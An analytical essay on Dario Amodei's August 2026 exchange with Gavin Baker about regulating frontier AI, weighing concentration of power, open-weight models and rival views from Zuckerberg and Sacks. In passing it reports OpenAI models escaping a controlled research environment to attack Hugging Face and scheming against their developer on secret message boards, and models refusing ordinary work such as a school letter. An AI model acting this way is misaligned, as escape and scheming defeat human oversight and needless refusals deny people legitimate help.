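# Dario Amodei's case for regulating frontier AI companies, from his August 2026 exchange with Gavin Baker

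## What Baker and Amodei said in August 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In August 2026 he and the technology investor Gavin Baker argued on the social network X about whether governments should regulate companies like Anthropic. Baker thought regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few favoured companies and politicians. Amodei replied that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, and that well-designed rules can hold back the leading AI companies, including his own, while leaving smaller rivals room to catch up. His main example was SB 53, a 2025 California law on transparency and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic had supported it before it became law.

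The argument began with something else: a remark that Baker attributed to Amodei on a podcast, and that Anthropic says Amodei never made.

Both men used several terms without defining them. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier company is one that builds such models. A developer whose models trail the frontier is a challenger, however rich its parent company. Training a model means adjusting a vast set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the model. Open-weight models are cheaper and more flexible but harder to control after release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and in July 2026 most of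 the important ones were Chinese.

"Anyone with the hardware" is a real restriction. Compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model, is expensive, and a free download does not pay for it. (Engineers count training compute in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and some laws use that count to decide which developers they cover.)

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates, for instance because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. Everyone in this dispute says they fear concentration of power, in which a few companies or governments gain outsized economic, political or military control. Baker and Amodei both switched between economic and political concentration without always saying so.

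### The people and their interests

Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of Atreides Management, an American hedge fund. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), the fullest record of the exchange, describes him as an early investor in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and a frequent guest on *All-In*, a technology and business podcast.

The SpaceX investment matters because SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and leases it a data center, as the newsletter Signal/Noise describes in *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*. SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude, and in the week of the exchange it completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that also competes with Anthropic. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for a data center with 220,000 Nvidia chips. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can leave on ninety days'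 notice. If Baker has kept his stake, he gains both when Anthropic loses customers to Grok and when it pays its rent, so it is hard to say how the investment would bias him. As a technology investor, he has a clearer interest in light regulation and in data centers getting built.

David Sacks, one of the four hosts of *All-In*, is a former PayPal executive turned venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "AI czar". In July 2026 Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) still described him as a White House technology adviser and AI investor, and reported him arguing that America needed a hands-off policy to stay ahead of China. So he had both money and a policy at stake. In October 2025, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025), Sacks responded to Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, by accusing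 the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for a rush of state AI laws that he thought was hurting startups. Clark, Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic partly because, PYMNTS notes, they thought OpenAI was drifting from its commitment to safety.

Amodei's own interest was the largest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), and Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) put its second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, a fourteenfold rise. Signal/Noise gave the target for the offering as $2 trillion, with October as the date. (Anthropic had filed its offering document by 27 October, when Mowshowitz mentioned it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).)

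A chief executive in that position wants investors to believe that his company will earn enormous sums, but doesn't want governments to conclude that it has grown too powerful to leave alone. Signal/Noise read Amodei's posts as a message to the market: "The argument reads like safety. It prices like equity." That reading has some merit, since a technology that concentrates power benefits whoever owns shares in the winner. But Amodei was also asking for rules that would, by his account, slow his own company down, which would be an odd way to attract investors before a share sale.

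### The podcast remark and the denials

On the *All-In* episode of 14 August, Baker said several people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." He called this the Anthropic maximalist vision, in which only Anthropic and governments remain. In 瓦砾村夫's transcript, he sounds more amused than alarmed. He thought Anthropic was performing very well and felt sure it had stronger models than Fable, the one it was then selling. But he would not bet on the prediction, and he said the company was a long way from recovering rockets. Jason Calacanis, another host, joked that somebody would still have to deliver lunch. Sacks took the remark more seriously, as a bad sign and close to the hubris of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Baker said he would urge Amodei never to say such a thing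 to anyone again.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, answered on X the same day. He called the statement "completely false", a phrase that Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* also quotes. Douglas said he liked Baker's views, but that whoever had told Baker this was lying to support a story that certain people badly wanted the public to believe. He complained that the same people would say both that Anthropic had no lasting advantage over its rivals and that it might be the last company standing.

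Douglas attached a passage from an essay by Amodei under the heading "Economic concentration of power". Amodei warns there that when wealth is concentrated among very few people, they can steer policy while ordinary people lose their economic leverage, and the bargain that democracy rests on may fail. Douglas wrote that Anthropic worried about exactly this and that no government should let a company have so much influence. He also called AI the most competitive market in the world. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, responded, "Complete and utter nonsense."

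None of this settles what Amodei said. Baker did not claim to have heard the remark himself, name the people who told him, or say whether they had heard it from Amodei or from someone else. The two people who denied it both work for Anthropic, and neither can have been present at every conversation Amodei has had, although a communications chief would presumably ask him before issuing such a flat denial. The story also resembled an older accusation, which an X account recalled during the row. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had once described Amodei's position as being that AI is so frightening and so expensive that only Anthropic should build it. That is much less extreme than wanting Anthropic to be the only private company on earth. The rumour could have grown from Huang's description as people retold it, but nobody has shown that it did.

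Even if Amodei did say it, the reported words are ambiguous. Baker presented them as a boast, but they could as easily have been a warning, since Amodei had published an essay about that kind of danger.

### Baker's reply

Baker replied in a long post on 15 August. He thanked Douglas for setting the record straight and did not defend the quotation further. The "larger issue", he wrote, was that "multiple very serious people in Silicon Valley" had heard some version of it and believed it, because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". As evidence, he cited the essay Douglas had just posted. Douglas had offered it as proof that Anthropic fears concentrated economic power, but Baker took it as proof that Amodei expects such power and therefore wants careful regulation. These readings are compatible, since people often fear what they expect. The real disagreement was over the remedy.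 Baker argued that either regulation concentrates AI in a few chosen companies and politicians, or society distributes it widely, a choice Amodei would reject. Baker preferred wide distribution and quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in support.

Baker then said Amodei had already lost the argument in practice, and gave two reasons. The first was that in July an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and according to Baker only an open model could fix the problem. (Signal/Noise reports that a leading American model refused to help because it could not tell the defenders from an attacker, and that Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2.) The second was an open letter organised by Huang, whose signatories asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only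 frontier company that declined, according to Axios. Amodei had signed a different letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison's (2026) summary, its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

The rest of Baker's post concerned tone. He accepted that Amodei warned about AI in good faith, but thought the warnings were helping campaigns to ban data centers, and he expected the campaigners to use clips of Amodei in advertisements. He thought Amodei was making it less likely that AI would help to cure most diseases and lengthen people's lives. Baker argued that, with a share offering near and the push for regulation defeated at least for now, Amodei should become a more positive advocate for his industry. If regulation later proved necessary, people would listen to him more because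 he had been open to the alternative. Baker added that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation as the main risk to Anthropic, a risk he attributed to Amodei's own words and conduct.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied in two long posts at 6:44 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday 15 August. He seldom writes on X, as he mentioned. The posts had about 8.5 million views by the middle of the next day.

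In the first post, which was about regulation, Amodei called Baker's alternatives "a false choice", argued that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it, and listed proposals that Anthropic had favoured because they spare smaller competitors. He also denied having lost, pointing out that the Trump administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release. He said he was "very supportive" of that, subject to the details.

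In the second post, he rejected the complaint that his tone had been too negative. He wrote that the public's dislike of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry (quoted in Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, 2026), and that its causes went back decades. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that "actually curing cancer" would do more for them than any marketing campaign.

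Baker sent a friendly reply about twenty minutes later. He praised Amodei for arguing in public and agreed about curing cancer, but still thought that an even balance between risks and benefits might lean too far towards the risks, given how people's minds work. He did not return to regulation. Musk reposted Amodei's answer and called the exchange an interesting conversation.

Sacks was less satisfied. He wrote that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues, and predicted that such an agency would hold American companies back while China went ahead. According to Kahn, Sacks also pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim that started the exchange.

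Sacks was right about that. Amodei does not mention the quotation in either post. In Kahn's account, he added that a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies, but neither post contains that remark. De Marigny had already denied the quotation for him, and Amodei may have seen no need to repeat the denial. Still, he was the one person who could have denied it first-hand, and he wrote at length to Baker, who had spread it, without doing so. His case for regulation does not depend on whether he said it. He builds that case on a claim he makes openly in the first post, that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power".

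## Amodei's argument, step by step

Amodei made his case for regulation in a single post of about 500 words. He gave his examples of good rules before he explained why AI needs any, so the argument is easier to judge in a different order:

1. AI tends to concentrate power, for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation.
2. Open-weight models help somewhat, but they shift power towards whoever has the most compute.
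3. Whether regulation concentrates power depends on what it contains, and fair institutions can spread power out.
4. Rules can bind the leading companies and spare the challengers.
5. The rules that Anthropic has supported do this.

Amodei concluded that the right "rules of the road" could reduce the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and misaligned AI (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). He argued that the same rules could constrain the frontier companies while still allowing open-weight models.

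### Why he called the choice false

The Japanese site TechFeed gives a fuller version of Baker's choice, in which AI is either too dangerous to spread or too dangerous to concentrate. Baker added that betting on absolute power to look after humanity has rarely turned out well. In Kahn's report, Sacks said more briefly that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

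Amodei doubted that spreading AI widely would really spread the power, and he denied that regulating AI must concentrate it.

His doubt about spreading comes from the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. These are measured patterns showing that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. If more compute reliably produces a better model, the company that can spend the most can expect to have the best one, and can use what it earns to pay for the next. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described a further loop in which AI helps to design its successor, so whoever is ahead may get further ahead. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a similar argument. AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, and the few parties able to pay for them may capture all the value they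 create. The essay raises the concern that concentration could be the "default path", though the power might end up with the AI itself.

But the scaling laws alone don't show that power will become concentrated. They describe prediction error, not profits or votes. A company with more compute gains power over others only if customers or armies care about the difference between the best model and the second best, and if rivals can't copy the best one cheaply. Amodei himself warned, in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips. A lead of a few months may still be very valuable, but it isn't obviously enough to leave a few companies in charge.

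Amodei accepted that open weights "help some", but argued that even a free model needs compute to run, so the companies with the most chips gain the most from it too. He said these were roughly the frontier companies, plus perhaps the hardware makers. In July he had called harmless open-weight models "a public good" and agreed that they strengthened competition for at least some uses. Baker could accept all of this and still think open models are the best remedy available.

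Amodei objected to what he called a Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with regulatory capture, and regulatory capture with concentration of power. He also didn't fully accept the opposite view, common outside the industry, that regulation constrains companies and helps ordinary people. Kahn agreed that the choice was false and offered restaurants as evidence. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that regulation needn't kill competition. But restaurants would compete with or without regulation, because opening one is cheap compared with training a frontier model. A chain also doesn't improve its food by building bigger kitchens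 the way an AI company improves its models with more computing power.

To show that Baker posed a false choice, Amodei needed to identify only one possible set of rules that wouldn't hand AI to a few favourites. He probably did, but persuading Baker to want such rules would take more than showing that they are possible.

### What the court analogy requires

Amodei wrote that people who equate regulation with capture underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". He offered courts as what he called a crude analogy, saying they can feel stuffy and elitist but defend vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

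A court can decentralize power even though it has a lot of it. Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's deposit. Without a court, the landlord keeps the money because he already has it. A court applies a rule that existed before the dispute, and the judge gains nothing either way. She must give reasons for her decision, and the loser can appeal. She can seize money from the landlord's bank account, but she can't do it on a whim or keep any of it, and the same rule would apply in a dispute with her own landlord. The tenant, who has little power, can therefore use the court's. Amodei says that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, summarizes a similar argument by Alex Chalmers that decentralization works only inside a framework that can coordinate local actors, set boundaries and step in when things go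 wrong.

The comparison is a little unfair to Baker, who wasn't proposing mob justice. Without an AI regulator, the United States would still have contract law, liability for harm, antitrust law and courts to apply them. Amodei has to defend adding another institution with power over the companies, and it would resemble a court only if it had the features that make courts tolerable.

The regulator would need to be independent of both the companies and politicians. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself. Amodei apparently thinks it shouldn't. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned in November against trusting big tech to do so. Yet in August he supported ideas from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation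 that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal agency, but the brokers fund it. An AI version that worked the same way would depend on money from the companies it was supposed to restrain.

The regulator would also have to publish its standards in advance, so that officials couldn't choose the pass mark after seeing whose model it was. Good standards are hard to set in advance in a field that changes every few months. Amodei admitted in January that Anthropic, in its own voluntary safety policy, had repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important and later looked silly. Fixed standards would give the same mistakes the force of law, but a regulator that could revise its standards freely would have the discretion that a court is supposed to lack. Amodei hasn't resolved this problem, which may be too hard to settle in a post on X.

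Appeals would have to be quick. According to an analysis that Willison (2026) quoted in June, frontier companies recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins, so every week of delay is expensive. If an appeal took a year, the model would be obsolete by the time the company won. Many companies would give the officials what they wanted instead of appealing, and a small company with only one product might give in first.

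The American government has already shown what happens without these protections. In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic responded by switching Fable 5 off worldwide. The restriction was temporary. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim objects to this kind of White House discretion and warns Trump's supporters that they won't like such discretion if Democrats win in 2028.

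In this episode, politicians already had discretionary control of AI under export law, and the lack of an AI statute protected nobody. That favours Amodei, provided that a new law would replace this discretion and not just add to it. Baker could still cite the episode as evidence of what politicians do when they get control of AI.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei asked for some of the protections that a court would provide. He wanted the government to be able to block a model, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Officials would have to consider an outside assessment, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he didn't say in the essay what they would be.

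He was more specific about protecting citizens from the state. He thought anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them, and that autonomous weapons should be subject to court orders as well as commanders' orders. These ideas are closer to the court analogy than his August examples, because they help the weaker party against the government itself.

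The analogy to courts doesn't support Amodei's proposal to regulate rich companies and exempt poorer ones, because a court applies the same law to rich and poor. The exemption may well be sensible, since a frontier company can do more harm, but somebody has to decide which companies qualify for it.

### Which power, and how much of it

In his August post, Amodei says that AI concentrates power but doesn't specify what kind. Kahn took him to mean economic power, which fits, because the scaling laws are about what a company can get for its money. In January, Amodei had distinguished more clearly between economic, political and military power.

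Amodei measured economic power against John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune came to about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. Amodei could imagine AI companies, chipmakers and businesses built on them taking in $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. The passage that Douglas posted included a warning that wealth on that scale can turn into political power. AI companies also have a more direct route to political power, since some of them have tens or hundreds of millions of users and could use their products to change those users' minds.

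A drone army run by AI would need very few people, so a handful could seize a country without persuading any soldiers to help. Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he feared, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and then AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to name AI companies because he runs one.

Amodei wants democracies to have more military power than autocracies, so he opposes selling powerful chips to China. In his July statement for Anthropic, he used the scaling laws to argue that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He therefore favours regulation that deliberately concentrates compute. This needn't be inconsistent with his objection to concentrated power, because he thinks democratic governments are safer than the alternatives. But it does mean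 that his objection depends on who has the power and who can check them, rather than on concentration as such.

Limiting how a company uses its power is also different from reducing that power. A company that passes its safety tests and publishes its reports still has its data centers, customers and revenue, and if the scaling laws favoured it before, they still do. Testing a model for biological weapons risks doesn't change who gets to build AI or who gets to decide. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that the debate about AI safety has concentrated on misuse, when those questions matter just as much.

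Slowing the leading models would do more to reduce anyone's lead than the other measures in Amodei's post. In January he had suggested a progressive tax, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, that would cut into economic power more directly, but he left it out of his August reply on regulation. Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a more drastic remedy in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Nationalisation would take power away from the companies but give it to politicians, which is half of what Baker feared.

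### What follows if the premises are true

Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that rules can reduce the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and misaligned models. Rules can do that only if the dangers are real, tests can detect them, and somebody can stop a model that fails. Amodei argues for much of this in his essays, but none of it depends on concentration, and the tests would be just as necessary if there were fifty equally matched AI companies.

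To show that rules can constrain the frontier companies, Amodei has to show that fair institutions are possible (premise 3) and that rules can single out the leaders (premise 4). He doesn't strictly need the claim that AI concentrates power with or without regulation (premise 1). But without it, he has no answer to people who think doing nothing is safe, and Baker could agree that harmless regulation is possible and still ask why anyone should take the risk. The claim about open weights (premise 2) is meant to rule out Baker's own remedy.

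The argument depends less on premise 5, that Anthropic's proposals fit the description. One real example would prove that such rules can exist, but they could exist even if Anthropic had never supported any. Premise 5 matters more to whether people should trust Amodei's advice about such rules.

The promise to leave room for open-weight models is the weakest part of Amodei's argument. It depends on going easier on models that trail the frontier, but those models can still be dangerous. If this year's best model can help somebody make a biological weapon, so can an open model that reaches the same level next year, and nobody can withdraw that model after release, as Amodei pointed out in July. He wanted mandatory tests then for all "sufficiently capable models", however far behind the leaders, but in August he praised tests that go easier on models behind the frontier. He could reconcile these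 positions by testing every dangerous model strictly and excusing the rest, but that would leave less room for open-weight models as they improved.

Amodei also argues that good rules are possible without showing how likely they are. He says that institutions can decentralize power "at their best", and that the "right" rules can do several things at once. Baker and Sacks could grant both points. They worry about the rules a legislature would actually pass after companies had lobbied it, and about how a later administration would use them. Amodei is aware of this problem. He wrote in January that regulations commonly backfire or worsen what they are supposed to fix.

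Amodei also gives no reason to think that rules would weaken the frontier companies as much as the scaling laws strengthen them. If AI concentrates power as strongly as he believes, reports and safety tests might make very little difference to who ends up with that power.

### How the argument developed

Amodei had worried publicly about the power of AI executives for some time before his exchange with Baker. When Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In the same interview, which Rogelberg describes in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026), he said he was uneasy about a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation. In a February 2026 podcast interview, reported in Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei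 expresses deep discomfort* (2026), he said that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" and that there was some randomness in who ended up running these companies. After the exchange with Baker, in a clip that Rupar (2026) posted on 13 September, he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and said that the government and the public needed a stake in it.

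These remarks are mostly about legitimacy. Nobody chose the executives, so somebody accountable to the public should have a say. That is a good reason for some kind of public oversight, but it is of little help to a legislator deciding whether to exempt small companies or what to do about open weights.

Amodei's January essay has many of the parts of the August argument, but in different places. He discussed SB 53 and similar laws as a response to the risk that AI might escape human control. He liked that they exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which were unlikely to produce frontier models anyway, because this minimised "collateral damage". He proposed countering concentrated wealth with taxes, philanthropy, and a relationship between the AI industry and government that depended less on political alignment. He also thought that AI companies might publicly promise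 not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

By June Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He wanted binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In that month's essay, he wrote that companies had captured states or behaved like them before, in America's Gilded Age and in the days of the East India Company, and that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He called regulation "one answer" to this problem. He also wanted AI companies to divide power internally, and gave the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

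In August he combined these points and added the court analogy. He also changed his emphasis on slowing down. In January he had called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going, and had allowed only for a slight moderation if export controls held them back first. In August he supported adjusting the pace of the best models while the others caught up. He didn't explain to Baker how this fit with his earlier objection.

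Amodei also changed his reason for exempting small companies. In January the exemption was meant to protect them from rules that weren't aimed at them, but by August it was meant to help them compete with Anthropic. This was a good answer to Baker, who had associated Amodei with concentrated power, but the new goal is harder to achieve. The exemption can spare small companies the paperwork by itself, but it weakens the leaders' position only if some of those companies gain on them.

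## The case for spreading AI widely and against a regulator

Some of Amodei's opponents fear concentrated power as much as he says he does. Baker thinks AI is too dangerous to centralise. He wants many different AIs, so that no single company's values reach everybody, and he thinks individuals should have a right to their own AI.

Baker quoted Zuckerberg, who has developed the argument at greater length. In a Wall Street Journal opinion piece on 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg (2026) rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Manton Reece, a blogger, read this as a veiled attack on Anthropic and called it ironic that Meta had itself concentrated power on the web. On 10 August Zuckerberg expanded the piece into a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

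### Why many AIs might be safer than one

Zuckerberg thinks a single superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, could never be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values above others'. He gives the example of a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. The stakes were low, but Baker worries about this kind of thing. With several models to choose from, the writer can use a different one.

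Zuckerberg then imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when he was wrong. Zuckerberg argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side can often afford much better representation. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems.

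In the lawyer example, a fair result depends on a judge to decide between two equally good lawyers and somebody to enforce the judgment, which is close to Amodei's point about institutions. The example also assumes that the lawyers are equal, but Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra compute to those who want to pay, so the richer side could still pay for its AI lawyer to do more work. Even so, most people would probably be better represented than they are today.

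An agent that runs on Meta's servers also falls short of the right Baker has in mind. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into. He also promises agents that pursue their users' goals, but within legal and safety limits that Meta would presumably set. To have an AI that no company could alter or withdraw, a person would need an open-weight model and the hardware to run it. Zuckerberg said only that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" open models.

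Amodei could accept nearly all of this. He doesn't propose a single AI, and he says he fears a monopoly too. The case for many AIs counts against regulation only if regulation would leave fewer of them. Amodei denies that it would when he calls Baker's alternatives a false choice.

### Whether defence would keep up

Spreading AI widely is safe only if capable models help defenders at least as much as attackers. If they help attackers more, giving everyone equal access leaves everyone vulnerable to attack.

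Zuckerberg is optimistic mainly because he thinks defenders have more resources than attackers. Citizens of a free society can get dangerous tools, but the police and the army have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, he expects defenders to have more compute to run the same models, and sometimes better models. He adds that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws, and that AI should eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He cites the recent example of Hugging Face, which turned to an open model after the attack in July.

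This is a good argument about software, but total compute matters less than where it goes. An attacker can pick a small hospital that hasn't installed its updates, and a nearby bank's strong defenses won't protect the hospital. Hugging Face had capable engineers. The attack on it was also unusual, because it came from a set of OpenAI models that, as Kahn recounts, had broken out of a controlled research environment. The episode is good evidence that defenders need access to strong models, but weaker evidence that access will keep them safe.

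Zuckerberg seems to recognise the problem. He wants frontier companies to give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets access. He says the government might need "some period of advantage" with the most advanced systems. The plan is sensible, and in proposing it he concedes that defenders need a head start. But under his plan, unlike Amodei's, nobody could delay a release until the repairs were finished.

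Biology is a harder case than cybersecurity. Zuckerberg writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Controlling materials makes sense whatever one thinks about AI models. Waiting for harmful cases is riskier, because it works only if the first one is small, and vaccines take longer to make and distribute than software updates. In July, he said that governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly where biological risks were concerned, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. That is closer to Amodei's position than most of the August essay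 is.

Another danger is that the AI itself escapes control. Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised Zuckerberg for worrying that somebody will monopolise AI rather than that everybody will lose control of it. It pointed to revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Fortune (2026) quoted a harsher critic, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who said Meta had chosen a path of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause.

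Platformer is a little unfair, since Zuckerberg does discuss control, but his own figures are alarming. He supposes that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. At that rate, a system with 1% of the world's compute would match the other 99%. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build so much compute that they can keep up in self-improvement while still devoting the large majority to people's own goals. But a majority of the compute would not protect against a hundredfold advantage, so the plan works only if several companies make the breakthrough at about the same time or copy it very quickly. Zuckerberg says companies copy innovations within months, but a few months might be too long if an AI were improving itself.

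### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks relies more on competition than on a theory of balanced power. In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he described the vigorous competition among AI companies as healthy and expected many specialised applications to share the value that others thought one superintelligence would capture. He also said that models were still "at zero" in setting their own objectives, which was easier to believe in August 2025 than after the attack on Hugging Face.

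Competition can improve safety. Businesses don't want a model that deletes their files, and rivals are happy to publicise each other's failures. But customers mostly punish companies for harms they suffer themselves. A company that spends three months making its model less useful to terrorists protects strangers, who don't pay it, and may lose customers to a rival that skipped the work. Zuckerberg describes a similar pressure when he says that any company that won't let its AI direct a substantial share of the company's compute towards self-improvement will fall behind.

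Sacks's second argument is that a regulator would merge corporate power with state power. The agency would need the companies' expertise to write its tests, and the companies would need the agency's permission to sell their products. Officials could then use that permission to press a company over its models' answers, and the company could use its expertise to suggest safety standards that its rivals would fail. Benzinga's *David Sacks Rips Bernie Sanders' 50% AI Ownership Plan* (2026) reports that in June Sacks said Senator Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the largest AI companies would create "Central Government AI". Testing a model is a much smaller intrusion than owning its maker, but Sacks's fear of a merger is reasonable wherever officials can choose which companies to approve.

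The phrase "DMV for AI" was mainly a complaint about delay. Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn asked what was so bad about a DMV. He wrote that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that regulation isn't the main reason a few large firms dominate the car industry. He also thought food safety rules plainly leave the public better off.

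None of this addresses the queue for approval. American carmakers, not the DMV, certify that new designs meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if something goes wrong. Approving AI models before release would be more like approving drugs. The car system might suit a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not an open-weight one.

### The race with China

Sacks had been making the China argument since at least July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and proposals for federal agencies to approve models. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block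 models, backed by penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Sacks wanted "permissionless innovation," which he said had won America the internet, with targeted measures for particular risks.

Zuckerberg thinks a lead of even two months is very valuable, and that delaying American releases by one month could put that lead at risk.

A stronger version of the objection is that American regulators have no direct control over a Chinese company that publishes its weights. If they delayed an American model for safety reasons, Americans could download a Chinese one with the same dangerous abilities. Domestic tests can still protect people, but only while American models are ahead, which is also when the new dangers first appear.

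Kimi K3 is poor evidence that regulation makes America fall behind, because Moonshot caught up while the United States had no general licensing system for AI. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much AI regulation was the reason. He thought America should at least consider working with China on AI for the global good. Kahn pointed out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's, and that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. Neither example shows that China would hold back a model for safety tests. Nuclear weapons were also a government programme, and no private company lost customers by waiting.

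The harm from delay depends on whether the delays accumulate. If every American model spends a month in testing, the tenth model arrives one month late, just like the first, because developers can work on the next model while officials test the current one. They still lose a month of sales on each model. But if models arrive faster than officials can test them, each one waits longer than the last. So Sacks's objection is strong against an understaffed agency that tests everything, and much weaker against one that tests a few frontier models to a deadline.

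Zuckerberg allows for the second kind. He writes that taking longer to reduce new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead. He objects to applying a rigid timetable every time. Like Amodei, he also supports restricting chip exports to slow China down, and a longer American lead would leave more time for tests.

### What the *All-In* hosts answered

The hosts returned to the subject on 21 August, after Amodei's posts, and Sacks focused on Amodei's support for a body like FINRA. He said that FINRA mainly protects big banks from startups, and that an AI version would really be a government agency with the power to approve models before release, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

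Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) describes the stages by which he expected a ban on open models to arrive. Companies would agree to voluntary standards and tests, and a legislature would later make them compulsory. Regulators would then apply the same standards to open and closed models in the name of fairness. Open models would fail these standards because nobody can monitor or withdraw them once they are released, so they would effectively be banned without anyone having to call it a ban.

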